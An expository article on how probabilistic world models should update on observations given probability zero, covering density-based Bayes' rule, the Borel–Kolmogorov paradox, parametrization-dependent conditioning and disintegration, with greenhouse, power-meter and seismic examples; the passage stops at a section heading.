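# How AI world models should update on observations they assigned zero probability

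## What does it mean for a world model to give an observation probability zero?

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that represents what state its surroundings may be in, how that state changes when the agent acts, and what the sensors will register. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found that researchers in video generation, robotics and reinforcement learning use the term for very different systems, with no consensus on what such a model should predict. In the probabilistic sense, a world model is a probability distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations they produce, which an agent uses to predict observations and update its beliefs.

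To update its beliefs on an observation, a Bayesian agent divides by the probability its model gave that observation. When that probability is zero, the division is undefined. An agent with an idealised continuous sensor runs into this problem at every reading, and other agents run into it for reasons unrelated to continuity.

### An ordinary update

Suppose a program manages a greenhouse. The hidden state is whether the heater works, and the sensor reads "cold", "mild" or "hot". The program initially assigns a 90% probability to the heater working. The sensor reads "cold" 5% of the time when the heater works and 70% of the time when it is broken. With the corresponding probabilities for "mild" and "hot", the whole model fits in a table.

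| | cold | mild | hot | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heater works | 0.045 | 0.765 | 0.090 | 0.900 |
| heater broken | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| total | 0.115 | 0.790 | 0.095 | 1.000 |

Each of the six inner cells is an outcome. An event is a set of outcomes ("the sensor shows cold" is the left-hand column), and a probability distribution gives every event a number between 0 and 1, in such a way that the probabilities of non-overlapping events add up and the whole table gets 1. The probability of one event given another comes from the ratio formula:

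P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

Now the sensor shows "cold". The probability of "broken and cold" is 0.070 and the probability of "cold" is 0.115, so the probability of a broken heater rises from 0.10 to 0.070/0.115, or about 0.61. In effect, the program removes the other two columns and scales up the "cold" column until it sums to 1. It couldn't do this if every entry in that column were zero.

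Agents repeat this step as the world moves on. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, describe a system in which a language model writes candidate world models as computer code, and they give the standard form of the recursion for a world with finitely many states. If Q(s) is the agent's current probability for state s, then after action a and observation o the new probability of state s′ is

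Q′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) Q(s),

where T is the probability of moving from s to s′ and O is the probability of observing o on arrival there. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the division is still there behind it: the agent has to divide the right-hand side by its total over all s′, and that total is the probability of the observation.

### An exact reading

Suppose the program has a better thermometer, which reports the temperature as a real number without rounding. Its readings follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 2 °C, centred on 20 °C if the heater works and on 12 °C if it is broken. The thermometer reads exactly 15 °C.

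The ratio formula works when the observation is a range of readings around 15. A reading between 14.5 and 15.5 has a probability of about 0.0149, and the formula gives a probability of 0.44 that the heater is broken. A reading between 14.95 and 15.05 has a probability of about 0.0014, and the formula gives 0.45. Each time the range narrows tenfold, its probability falls about tenfold, and a reading of exactly 15 has probability zero. "Broken and exactly 15" also has probability zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) calls this the "zero denominator problem". An event to which the model gives probability zero is called a null event.

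The bell curve's height at 15 °C is a probability density. A density is a function whose integral over a region gives the region's probability. Its value at a point is not a probability, because it can exceed 1 (readings spread evenly over a tenth of a degree have a density of 10 per degree) and it changes with the units. In the greenhouse model, the density at 15 °C is about 0.0144 per degree Celsius, which is 0.0080 per degree Fahrenheit at the same temperature (59 °F).

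Textbooks deal with exact readings by putting densities where the ratio formula had probabilities. With x for the hidden quantity and y for the reading,

p(x given y) = p(x, y) / p(y),

a recipe that works, as Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, state it, only if the denominator is finite and strictly positive. For the greenhouse it gives 0.0065/0.0144, again about 0.45, in agreement with the narrow window. The two formulas look alike on the page. They are not the same formula, though, and dividing one height by another needs a justification that dividing one probability by another does not.

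### Why zero need not mean impossible

An event can have probability zero and still happen. The exact thermometer always shows some exact value, and every value had probability zero beforehand. Hájek makes the same point with a fair coin tossed forever. An endless run of heads has probability zero, but so does every other endless sequence, so if that made the run of heads impossible, no sequence could happen. Probabilities given an event with probability zero also seem meaningful. If someone tosses a fair coin in the next room, the probability of heads given that the thermometer reads exactly 15 is surely one half.

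Every individual point can have probability zero even though the total probability is 1, because the standard axioms only require probabilities to add up over non-overlapping events that can be put in a list, even an endless one. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers between 14 and 16 can't be listed this way, so the axioms don't require the zeros of the individual points to add up to the probability of the interval.

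No probability distribution can give every exact reading on a continuous scale a positive probability, however small. Hájek gives the proof in full, and Easwaran gives it briefly in a parenthesis in *Conditional Probabilities*. For any whole number n, at most n readings can have a probability above 1/n, because the probabilities of n + 1 such readings would add up to more than 1. For example, at most ten readings can have a probability above 1/10. Every positive number is above 1/n for some n, so a search through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on finds every reading with positive probability. Each step finds only finitely many, so these readings can be put on a list, even if the list is infinite. No list can contain every reading on a continuum. A model can therefore give positive probability to some special readings, such as the top of the scale on a thermometer that sticks there when it overheats,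 but it must give zero to all the readings outside some list.

Whether a world model can give every possible observation a positive probability depends on whether the observations form a continuum. If they fit on a list, the model can give 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. Pruss (2019) uses this in *Regularity*. A fixed language can plausibly describe only countably many situations (as many as fit on a list), so a Bayesian needs probabilities for only countably many events, and every one that is not self-contradictory can have a positive probability. Easwaran is less willing to set the continuum aside, because scientists treat every hypothesis of the form "this quantity is greater than p/q" as meaningful, where p and q are whole numbers. There are only countably many such hypotheses, but together they generate uncountably many of the form "this quantity is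 exactly r".

The two positions are closer than they look, because Pruss's events are closed only under finite combinations, and pinning down a real number generally takes infinitely many comparisons with fractions. Which position fits an agent depends on whether we are describing its hardware, which distinguishes finitely many readings, or its model, which designers usually write using bell curves and real-valued states. Another way to avoid probability zero is to allow infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n, but Easwaran regards this as effectively equivalent to letting the probability be zero.

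### Four kinds of zero

"Probability zero" covers four situations, and they go wrong in different ways.

**Exact readings.** The thermometer is a continuous sensor, so a reading of exactly 15 has probability zero and the ratio formula fails. The density at 15 is positive, so the density formula gives an answer, which does not depend on how an engineer expresses the reading. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) work through the general case in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*. Many thermometers measure electrical resistance, which a smooth one-to-one conversion turns into a temperature. The conversion multiplies the density by a factor that depends only on the reading, not on the state of the heater. From Celsius to Fahrenheit, the factor is 1/1.8. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the density formula and cancels, so the probability of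 a broken heater is 0.45 on either scale.

**Derived conditions.** Suppose the greenhouse has two beds, and the program takes it as given that their temperatures are exactly equal. On a plane with one axis for each temperature, equality is a diagonal line. A line has no area, so a model with a density on the plane gives it probability zero. Here the updated probabilities do depend on the parametrization, the choice of variables used to describe outcomes or an event. Trésor and Lukashchuk give an example with two independent quantities, each following a bell curve centred on 0. If the modeller writes equality as "the difference is 0", the density formula makes values near 0 the most probable for the first quantity. If the modeller writes it as "the ratio is 1", that quantity's density falls to zero at 0, even though the prior and the line are the same.

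Nothing cancels this time, because a difference of 0.1 can correspond to many ratios, so going from differences to ratios is not a change of units. The classic version of the puzzle concerns great circles on a sphere, and *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) records that Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms, called it a "Borelian paradox". Saad writes in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) that there is no canonical way to condition on such an equality. Yan and colleagues go further and call conditioning on it invalid. In their example, a geophysical model with two unknown velocities already treats the velocities as different, so a modeller who believes they are equal should have started with one velocity.

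**Ruled-out readings.** The support of a model is the smallest closed set to which the model gives probability one ("closed" means that the set includes its own boundary). A bell curve has the whole number line as its support, so the greenhouse model used so far rules out no temperature. If we replace it with a model in which all readings fall between 0 and 40 °C, and the thermometer reads 57 °C, a whole interval around that reading has probability zero. The density there is also zero, so the density formula gives 0/0, just as the ratio formula does. Changing the units doesn't help, because zero times any conversion factor is still zero. The same problem can arise with discrete observations: the three-word sensor would also produce 0/0 if its "hot" column held only zeros and it reported "hot". Saad takes it to be "without controversy" that such an update is undefined for discrete observations.

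In Six and colleagues' work, a language model writes the observation models. These are usually deterministic, predicting one observation for each hidden state, so one wrong square in a predicted map would give the real observation probability zero. Six and colleagues soften the predictions to avoid this.

Philosophers disagree about whether a probability conditional on an excluded event means anything. Hájek holds that the probability of tails given tails is 1, even for someone who has already learned that the coin landed heads. Easwaran sees no clear meaning in that probability. On his account, a conditional probability resembles an ordinary "if" sentence, such as "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did", which makes sense only while the speaker has not completely excluded the "if" part, and nobody updates on a hypothesis they have eliminated. This is persuasive for a coin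 whose result is known, but less so for an agent whose model was wrong. If a program gave zero probability to a thermometer reading of 57 and the thermometer then reads 57, the program still has to form new beliefs.

**Untaken actions.** A delivery robot's policy (the rule by which it picks actions) always sends it left at a junction. If the robot's world model covers its own actions as well as its observations, "right" has probability zero, and the probability of meeting an obstacle given that it turns right is 0/0. This can happen with only two actions and no continuous quantities.

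*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs that behave differently at the junction. An environment model takes the action as an input and predicts what the robot would observe after each action, including those it never takes. A joint model predicts actions and observations together. Its prediction for a particular action is the joint probability of the action and the observation, divided by the probability of the action. If the action has probability zero, this prediction is undefined, and the paper has the model output a special failure symbol then and at every later step. With a deterministic policy, this happens for every action but one. Renaming the actions would not change this, because the joint model contains no information about the road to the right.

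The two problems also arise at different times. A model that gave a reading of 57 probability zero faces the problem when that reading arrives. A robot that keeps to its policy will never observe itself turning right, but it needs the missing number earlier, while it is comparing the two roads. Easwaran calls such numbers "action probabilities" and holds that decision theory needs them for every act the agent could do, but also that they are irrelevant for acts the agent did not do. A robot that is certain of its choice before it has finished choosing falls somewhere between these two cases.

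## Why can one observation lead to two different updates?

When the program learns that two beds are equally warm, its new beliefs depend on how someone writes the equality.

### Two beds at the same temperature

Let X1 and X2 be how many degrees the greenhouse's two beds are above their target temperature (negative if below). The program treats X1 and X2 as independent and gives each a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. So it gives a probability of 0.38 that the first bed is within half a degree of its target. The program then learns that X1 = X2. What should it now believe about X1?

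The density formula needs an observed value of some quantity, so the program has to express "X1 = X2" in that form. It could record that the difference X1 − X2 is 0, or that the ratio X1/X2 is 1.

Take the difference first. If the first bed is at x and the difference is d, the second bed is at x − d. The joint density of x and d is therefore the prior density at the point (x, x − d):

(1/2π) exp(−(x² + (x − d)²)/2).

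At d = 0 this is (1/2π) exp(−x²). The difference follows a bell curve with variance 2, whose height at 0 is 1/(2√π). Dividing one by the other gives the new density of X1:

exp(−x²)/√π.

This is a bell curve centred on 0, narrower than the one the program started with. The probability that the first bed is within half a degree of its target rises from 0.38 to about 0.52.

With the ratio r, the second bed is at x/r. A small change in r moves the second bed by |x|/r² times as much, so the change of variables multiplies the density by |x|/r². At r = 1 the joint density is (|x|/2π) exp(−x²). Its integral over all x, which is the density of the ratio at 1, is 1/(2π). Dividing again gives

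|x| exp(−x²).

This density is zero at the target (x = 0) and peaks about 0.71 degrees above and below it. The probability that the first bed is within half a degree of its target falls to about 0.22. So the two calculations give opposite answers about whether the news makes a near-target temperature more or less likely.

The problem comes from a statistics exam. According to the online notes *Borel Paradox*, Proschan and Presnell reported in 1998 that students read the condition in three ways: as a difference of 0, as a ratio of 1, and as the answer "yes" to the question "are they equal?". The yes-or-no version doesn't remove the ambiguity, even though it looks the most neutral. "Yes" has probability zero, and Yan and colleagues point out that the distribution given such an answer is not uniquely defined.

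### A strip and a wedge

We can see where the disagreement comes from by replacing the exact condition with an approximate one that has positive probability, and then tightening it. Suppose the program simulates a million mornings from its model. If it keeps only those on which the two beds differ by less than 0.1 degrees, about 56,000 remain, and the first bed is within half a degree of its target on about 52% of them. If it instead keeps those on which the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1, about 32,000 remain, and the first bed is within half a degree of its target on about 22% of them. Tightening both tolerances tenfold leaves about a tenth as many mornings in each group but barely changes the percentages.

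The two filters keep different mornings. If the beds are 0.02 and 0.05 degrees above target, the difference is small (0.03 degrees) but the ratio is 0.4, so only the difference filter keeps the morning. If they are 2.00 and 2.15 degrees above target, the difference of 0.15 degrees is too large but the ratio is 0.93, so only the ratio filter keeps the morning.

On the plane with one axis for each bed, the difference filter keeps a strip around the diagonal line X1 = X2. With a tolerance of ε, the second bed can fall anywhere in a window of width 2ε, whatever the value x of the first. The ratio filter keeps a pair of wedges that meet at the origin. Its window for the second bed is about 2ε|x| wide, so it is four times as wide at 2 degrees as at half a degree and has zero width at 0. In both cases the prior density along the line is proportional to exp(−x²), which the strip multiplies by a constant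 and the wedges multiply by |x|. As ε shrinks, both regions close in on the same line, but these relative weights stay the same.

*The lion in the attic* (Bungert and Wacker, 2022) works through a mirror image of this example, with a sum of 0 and a ratio of −1, and describes the two regions as tubes and cones.

We can also explain the answer from the ratio by describing the point (X1, X2) in terms of its direction and distance from the origin. The ratio depends only on the direction, which is independent of the distance because X1 and X2 are independent standard normal quantities. The ratio therefore gives the program no information about the distance, so the probability that the point is within 0.71 of the origin stays at 0.22. On the diagonal, being that close to the origin means that both beds are within half a degree of their targets.

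The difference filter's strip has an even width only on a plot of one bed against the other. On a plot of the first bed against the ratio, the ratio filter's region has an even width instead. Choosing the strip because its even width looks natural therefore means preferring one way of measuring distances between outcomes, and the probabilities don't require that preference.

### A meridian on the globe

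The classic form of the puzzle is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which is set on a sphere. In Trésor and Lukashchuk's version, an object lies somewhere on the Earth's surface, and the prior is uniform, so regions of equal area have equal probability. A measurement then reveals which meridian the object is on. Where along the meridian is it likely to be?

One argument appeals to symmetry. A meridian and its continuation on the far side of the globe form a great circle, which cuts the sphere in half. A uniform prior favours no point on the sphere, and we can rotate any great circle onto itself, so stretches of equal length should be equally probable. The stretch of the meridian between 30° south and 30° north covers 60 of the 180 degrees from pole to pole, so by this argument the probability that the object is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/3.

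The other argument assumes that the observation measures longitude to within a small tolerance. The object then lies in a thin sliver that runs from pole to pole, shaped like the peel on an orange segment. A sliver one degree wide is about 111 km across at the equator, about 56 km at 60° north, and has no width at the poles. Its width at latitude φ is proportional to cos φ, and so is the probability density along the meridian. Integrating the density ½ cos φ from −30° to 30° gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is within 30° of the equator.

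The two posteriors also lead to different reports of the object's position. The object has a 50% probability of being within 45° of the equator under the uniform answer, but within 30° under the cosine answer. The equator is the most probable latitude under the cosine answer, while all latitudes are equally probable under the uniform answer.

A strip of even width around the great circle gives the uniform answer, and a wedge between two lines of longitude gives the cosine answer. Latitude and longitude are independent under the uniform prior, so an agent that learns only the longitude has no reason to change its beliefs about the latitude. Half of the Earth's surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so the cosine answer of 1/2 is the same as the prior probability.

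The same problem occurs on a flat surface, so the sphere's curvature doesn't cause it. *Radon-Nikodym theorem and conditioning* (2015), a set of lecture notes from Tel Aviv University, gives an example on a flat disc of radius 1. Suppose a point falls uniformly on the disc and we learn that it lies directly above the centre. We could describe this as a horizontal coordinate of 0 or as an angle of 90 degrees from the horizontal. If we condition on the horizontal coordinate, the point's height above the centre is uniformly distributed, so the probability that it is closer to the centre than to the edge is 1/2. If we condition on the angle, the density is proportional to the height, and the probability is 1/4.

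For the sphere, according to the same notes, the correct update depends on how someone got the great circle from the object's position. If the poles are fixed in advance and a surveyor reports the great circle through them and the object, the cosine answer is correct. If the surveyor instead picks a circle at random from all the great circles through the object, the uniform answer is correct. The agent may see the same circle in both cases.

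### The general rule

In all of these examples, someone describes a set by an equation g = 0, and the agent reaches the set through the values of g. A single formula covers them. The gradient of g, written ∇g, is the list of its rates of change along each axis, and its length |∇g| is the rate at which g changes as we move straight away from the set. If |∇g| is large, we soon reach a value of ε, so the region where g is between −ε and ε is thin. Its thickness is about 2ε/|∇g|. The probability near a point x of the set is therefore proportional to the prior density f(x) times that thickness. The factor 2ε is the same everywhere and cancels, which leaves

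posterior density at x ∝ f(x) / |∇g(x)|,

where the density is per unit of length along the set (or per unit of area, if the set is a surface). The formula needs g to be smooth near the set, and its gradient must not be zero there. Bungert and Wacker derive this kind of weighting by a change of variables. They also prove that the weights make no difference when the gradient has the same length all along the set.

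We can check the formula on the two beds. The gradient of X1 − X2 is (1, −1), whose length is √2 everywhere, so the posterior is proportional to the prior density along the diagonal, exp(−x²). The gradient of X1/X2 − 1 at the point (x, x) is (1/x, −1/x), whose length is √2/|x|, so dividing by it multiplies the density by |x|, as before. The ratio is undefined at the origin, but a single point doesn't affect the result. On a globe of radius 1, the gradient of longitude has length 1/cos φ, so dividing by it gives the cosine answer.

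Suppose we multiply g by a function h that is always positive. The product is zero exactly where g is zero, so the event is the same. On that set, the gradient of the product is h∇g, because the other term in the product rule, g∇h, is zero. The posterior weights are therefore divided by h.

This gives whoever writes the equation a great deal of control over the posterior. The equation

(X1 − X2) exp(−6 X1) = 0

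holds exactly when the two beds have the same temperature. Here h is exp(−6x) on the diagonal, so the posterior is proportional to exp(−x² + 6x), which is a bell curve centred on 3. The program would conclude that both beds are probably about three degrees too warm, and would give only about a 1 in 5,000 chance to the first bed being within half a degree of its target. Bungert and Wacker multiply by the exponential of a square instead. In the greenhouse, the corresponding equation is (X1 − X2) exp((X1 + X2)²) = 0, and it raises the chance to about 0.89.

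The event itself only restricts the posterior to the line. We can get any other smooth, positive density q on the line by choosing h proportional to exp(−x²)/q(x). This is what Bungert and Wacker mean when they write that almost any probability distribution on the set can serve as the posterior.

The formula also explains why changing units made no difference to the exact thermometer readings. Any smooth one-to-one change of scale multiplies the gradient by the same factor at every point of the set, and that factor cancels. For instance, an agent that uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is 0 when the beds are equal, gets the same posterior as one that uses the ratio. The window doesn't have to be symmetric either. Yan and colleagues note that a window that extends twice as far above the reading as below it leads to the same limit. The posterior changes only if h varies across the set,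 as it does when we switch from the difference to the ratio.

Real applications use less contrived equations than the one with exp(−6 X1), but the choice of equation can still matter. In *Designing Solutions to Geophysical Inverse Problems by Changing Variables*, Zhao, Curtis and Mosegaard (2026) consider two unknown seismic velocities, v1 and v2, each uniform between 0.5 and 2.5 km/s. They then add the condition that v1 is twice v2. Seismologists often work with slowness, which is 1 divided by velocity, and the condition then says that the slowness s2 is twice s1. Zhao and colleagues also describe the velocities by their sum and product, which turns the condition into 2 × sum² = 9 × product, provided we already know that v1 is the larger of the two. They find a different posterior for each of the three descriptions, and the gradient formula reproduces all three.

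| Variables | Condition written as g = 0 | Length of the gradient | Posterior density of v1 | Probability that v1 is above 2 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| velocities | v1 − 2v2 | constant | constant | 0.33 |
| slownesses | s2 − 2s1 | proportional to 1/v1² | proportional to v1² | 0.52 |
| sum and product | 2 × sum² − 9 × product | proportional to v1 | proportional to 1/v1 | 0.24 |

These are all ordinary choices. Zhao and colleagues use the different densities in standard tasks, such as mapping the ground from the travel times of seismic waves, and find that the estimates and their error bars can change dramatically. They conclude that a researcher could design a solution just by changing the variables.

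### From Bertrand to Jaynes

The puzzle began with an 1889 textbook by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He asked for the probability that two points chosen at random on a sphere are less than 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) apart. His first method was to fix one point and calculate the share of the sphere's surface within that distance of it, which is about 2.1 in a million. His second was to fix the great circle through both points as well. The circle contains 2,160 arcs of 10 minutes, two of them next to the fixed point, so the probability is 2/2,160, or about 930 in a million. Bertrand considered both answers equally valid. In his view, the problem was that the question didn't specify precisely enough what choosing points "at random" on a sphere meant.

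Émile Borel, one of the founders of measure theory, disagreed in a 1909 textbook. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* recounts that he accepted the answer based on area and rejected the one based on arcs. An arc with no width has probability zero, so any calculation has to use a thin bundle of great circles through the fixed point. The bundle is widest 90 degrees away from that point, so the other point is more likely to be there than near the fixed point. The gradient formula supports Borel's answer. It gives a density of ½ sin θ at an angle θ from the fixed point, which integrates to 2.1 in a million up to 10 minutes of arc, the same as the area calculation.

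Borel also asked how anyone would measure a longitude in practice. An astronomer measures an angle, and the same error in the angle covers more ground at the equator than near the poles. Surveyors could instead mark many meridians with lines of markers on the ground, but they would have to make the markers thinner towards the poles to keep neighbouring lines apart. Either way, the real observation is a region that narrows towards the poles.

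Kolmogorov took up the puzzle in his 1933 book, which set out the modern axioms of probability. He concluded that conditioning on "a given isolated hypothesis with probability zero" is inadmissible. A great circle has a conditional distribution only as one member of a family of circles that together cover the sphere, and he based his general definition of conditional probability on that idea.

Borel's requirement was stricter than Kolmogorov's. Kolmogorov required a family of sets, each of which could have probability zero, while Borel wanted a measurement realistic enough to produce regions of positive probability. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk think something like Borel's requirement is needed to rule out nonsense. Their paper, *The origins and legacy*, cites an example that Paul Lévy gave in 1959. Suppose a number is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and we learn that it differs from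 π/4 by a rational number. There are infinitely many such numbers, but they can be put in a list, so they can't all be equally probable, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zeros would add up to zero, instead of 1. The set belongs to a family that covers the whole interval, since we could replace π/4 with any other number. But no measurement, even an idealised one, could have that set as its result, so Lévy rejected the question of how probable each number in it is.

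The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued, in a passage quoted in Tel Aviv University's notes, that "great circle" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies which limit leads to it. People who appeal to symmetry have a band of even width in mind, while someone eating slices of an orange might think of a sliver. The same applies to the two beds. "X1 = X2" identifies a line, but to compute a posterior, an agent also needs to know which regions shrink to that line.

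Yan and colleagues hold that an arbitrary null event has no natural sequence of shrinking regions, so we shouldn't hope to define a posterior for it. In their note *Response to*, Mosegaard and Curtis (2026) grant that Kolmogorov's approach removes the inconsistency from the mathematics but deny that it does so for physics. They derive the cosine answer by treating the great circle as one of the meridians, and the uniform answer by treating it as one of a family of parallel circles. They object that a physical result can't depend on which family a mathematician picks.

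To argue that there is one correct answer, Mosegaard and Curtis imagine a planet where meteorites land evenly over the whole surface. An observer reports that a particular family of meteorites with similar orbits will land exactly on a given great circle, but not where on it. Given enough time, anyone could measure the density of impacts along the circle with a yardstick and no coordinates, and Mosegaard and Curtis say it would be constant. The measurement would have a single result, but the even spread of all meteorites doesn't imply that this family's impacts are evenly spread along its circle, because meteorites with similar orbits could hit one stretch more often than another. The constant density is a further assumption about that family, and it determines the update just as a choice of shrinking regions does in the other derivations.

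## How does conditioning on a measurement fix the answer?

An agent with a sensor has more information than someone who is told only that a point lies on a certain great circle, because the agent's model also covers the other readings the sensor could have given. Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability uses those other readings. It requires a rule that gives a distribution for every possible reading, and the average of those distributions, weighted by the probability of each reading, must equal the prior.

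Suppose a meter measures the power that a current produces in a one-ohm resistor. The power in watts is the square of the current in amperes, so the meter can't distinguish a current of 2 from a current of −2, which flows in the opposite direction. The agent's world model gives the current X a standard normal distribution, and the meter reports Z = X² without rounding. It reads 4. Presumably the agent should now give probability one half to each of 2 and −2. But the reading had probability zero, so the ratio formula can't give that answer.

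### A rule for every reading

The sigma-algebra of a measurement is the collection of events whose truth an observer could learn from it. The power meter's sigma-algebra contains "the current is stronger than 1 ampere in either direction", but not "the current is positive". An event belongs to it only if it includes a current of −x whenever it includes a current of x.

*Pointwise defined version of conditional expectation with respect to a random variable* (Wacker, 2020) gives a smaller example. Someone rolls a die, and an observer learns only whether the result was low (1 or 2) or high (3 to 6). The sigma-algebra has four members: "low", "high", "low or high" and the impossible event. The average roll is 1.5 among the low results and 4.5 among the high ones. Weighting these averages by the probabilities of a low and a high result, 1/3 and 2/3, gives the overall average of 3.5.

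The function that equals 1.5 on low rolls and 4.5 on high rolls is the conditional expectation of the roll. With a continuous meter we can't compute such averages by dividing, so Kolmogorov made the averaging property the definition. The conditional expectation of a quantity given Z is a function of the reading alone that has the same average as the quantity over every event in Z's sigma-algebra. A conditional probability is the special case where the quantity is 1 if an event A happens and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the density of the readings, the rule h(z) for the probability of A has to satisfy

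P(A and Z in C) = ∫ h(z) p(z) dz, with the integral taken over C,

for every set C of readings that has a probability.

Let A be "the current is positive". The constant rule h(z) = 1/2 passes the test, because the prior is symmetric and positive currents account for exactly half the probability of any set of readings. Suppose another rule k also passes, and let C be the set of readings where h is larger than k. Both rules have the same integral over C, so h − k integrates to zero there. Since h − k is positive everywhere on C, C must have probability zero. The same argument applies to the readings where k is larger, so any two correct rules agree except on a set of readings with probability zero.

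The averaging test needs a posterior for every possible reading. Yan and colleagues point out that such a family of posteriors can be combined to recover ordinary positive probabilities, but that a single posterior for one null event is not enough. If someone proposes odds of 9 to 1 given a reading of 4, and says nothing about other readings, we can't check those odds against the prior.

### From separate probabilities to a posterior

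The definition so far gives a separate rule for each event, such as "the current is positive" or "the current is above 1". The Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that each rule exists, but doesn't construct it. An agent also needs the probabilities these rules give at any particular reading to form a single probability distribution.

Chang and Pollard (1997), in *Conditioning as disintegration*, explain why this could fail. For any sequence of non-overlapping events, the conditional probabilities add up correctly except on some null set of readings, but that set can be different for every sequence. There are uncountably many sequences, and uncountably many null sets can together cover every reading. There might then be no reading whose conditional probabilities add up correctly for every sequence.

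A regular conditional distribution avoids this defect. It assigns a full posterior to each reading, and the posteriors average back to the prior. One always exists if the hidden states form a standard Borel space, which means we can label every state with its own number between 0 and 1 so that events correspond to ordinary sets of numbers. Finite or infinite lists of real numbers meet this condition, as do continuous signals over a stretch of time. The condition helps because a countable list of events then determines the whole distribution. For a current, the events "X is at most q", for every fraction q, are enough. Each event on the list adds one null set of bad readings, and countably many null sets together are still null.

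Chang and Pollard recommend a slightly stronger requirement, disintegration. Each posterior must put all its probability on the level set of its reading, the set of states that produce that reading. For a power reading of 4, those states are 2 and −2. Their existence theorem covers the usual models on metric spaces, provided that some countable list of yes-or-no questions can distinguish any two readings. By the same theorem, two disintegrations of the same prior can differ only on a single null set of readings, which is the same for every event.

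Uniqueness gives the answer for the power meter with little calculation. If we swap x and −x everywhere, the prior and each level set stay the same, so swapping the two points in every posterior produces another disintegration. By uniqueness, it must match the original at almost every reading, so the two roots have equal probability. Chang and Pollard use the same argument to show, without calculus, that for a two-dimensional bell curve and circles around its centre, the posterior is uniform around each circle.

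The same argument shows what goes wrong with the appeal to symmetry on the globe. Turning the globe about its axis slides every circle of latitude along itself, so an agent that measures latitude and reads 0 should spread its belief evenly along the equator. But a rotation that slides one meridian along itself moves the poles, so it carries other meridians to circles that aren't meridians. An agent that measures longitude therefore can't use this symmetry to justify spreading its belief evenly along a meridian.

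If the prior for the current is centred on 0.5 instead of 0, it is no longer symmetric, and its density at 2 is e² (about 7.4) times its density at −2. The slope of x² has the same size at both roots of 4, so the gradient formula doesn't change that ratio, and the probability of a positive current is about 0.88.

### Changing the units

Suppose the meter displays W = φ(Z) instead of Z, where φ is a smooth one-to-one function with a nonzero slope. To change watts to milliwatts, for example, φ multiplies by 1,000. If f is the prior density of the current, the gradient formula gives each square root x of the reading z the weight f(x)/|2x|. By the chain rule, conditioning on W divides both weights by the same number, |φ′(z)|. This factor, the Jacobian of the change of units, cancels as it did for the thermometer in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

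Da Costa, Pförtner and Cockayne (2025) prove the result in *Constructive Disintegration and Conditional Modes* for any one-to-one relabelling φ that turns events into events in both directions, so it doesn't depend on slopes. Attaching the posterior for Z = z to the label φ(z) leaves it concentrated on the right set, because "W = φ(z)" and "Z = z" are the same set of currents. The posteriors still average back to the prior, because each set of readings keeps its probability under its new name. So the relabelled family is a disintegration for W, and by uniqueness it is the only one, up to a null set.

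### The other level sets

A different meter can identify the same two possible currents and still lead to a different posterior. Suppose a second meter displays X² when the current X is negative and X + 2 when it is positive. Like the first meter, it reads 4 exactly when the current is 2 or −2.

The second meter reads between 3.99 and 4.01 for positive currents between 1.99 and 2.01, a range 0.02 wide, and for negative currents with strengths between about 1.9975 and 2.0025, a range 0.005 wide. The prior density is about the same in both ranges, so a positive current is four times as probable as a negative one. An agent with the second meter should give a positive current a probability of 0.8, while an agent with the first should give it 0.5.

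The meters group the other currents differently. The first meter reads 9 for currents of 3 and −3, while the second reads 5 for currents of 3 and −√5. Da Costa and colleagues conclude more generally from their two results that the posterior depends on the whole family of level sets and on which member of the family the agent observed. The observed level set alone isn't enough to determine the posterior, because the gradient matters too, but the numbers that label the level sets have no effect.

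This explains the example of the two greenhouse beds. The difference and the ratio of their temperatures share one level set, the diagonal, where the temperatures are equal. The other level sets of the difference are lines parallel to the diagonal, while those of the ratio are lines through the origin, so learning the difference is not the same as learning the ratio. Some philosophers think a good theory of updating shouldn't let the answer depend on which of these was measured.

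### What the theory leaves open at a single reading

The averaging test can't detect a change on a null set of readings, and a single reading is a null set. Yan and colleagues give an example with waiting times. An unknown rate θ has prior density 4θ exp(−2θ), and the waiting time y, for a bus perhaps, follows an exponential distribution with that rate. Bayes' rule gives a posterior proportional to

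θ² exp(−(2 + y)θ).

We can change the rule only at y = 42, making the posterior there exp(−θ). The altered rule is also a correct conditional distribution. If y is measured in minutes, then after a 42-minute wait the ordinary rule gives an expected rate of 3/44, or about 0.07 buses per minute, while the altered rule gives one bus per minute.

Yan and colleagues regard such differences as trivial, since two people who use the two rules have probability zero of getting a reading on which they disagree. That is a good defence of any rule that a designer fixes in advance, but it is less reassuring once a reading has arrived. Every exact reading had probability zero beforehand, so the theory does not determine the posterior for whichever one the agent gets. For the power meter, the definition would even allow the agent to put all its belief on −2 when the reading is 4. Wacker calls the situation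 "highly unsatisfactory", since a single reading is the only thing we wanted to condition on.

In practice nobody writes down the altered rule, because the density formula gives the sensible one. But then something other than the averaging property determines the posterior, and it would be good to know what.

### Tjur's limit and continuity

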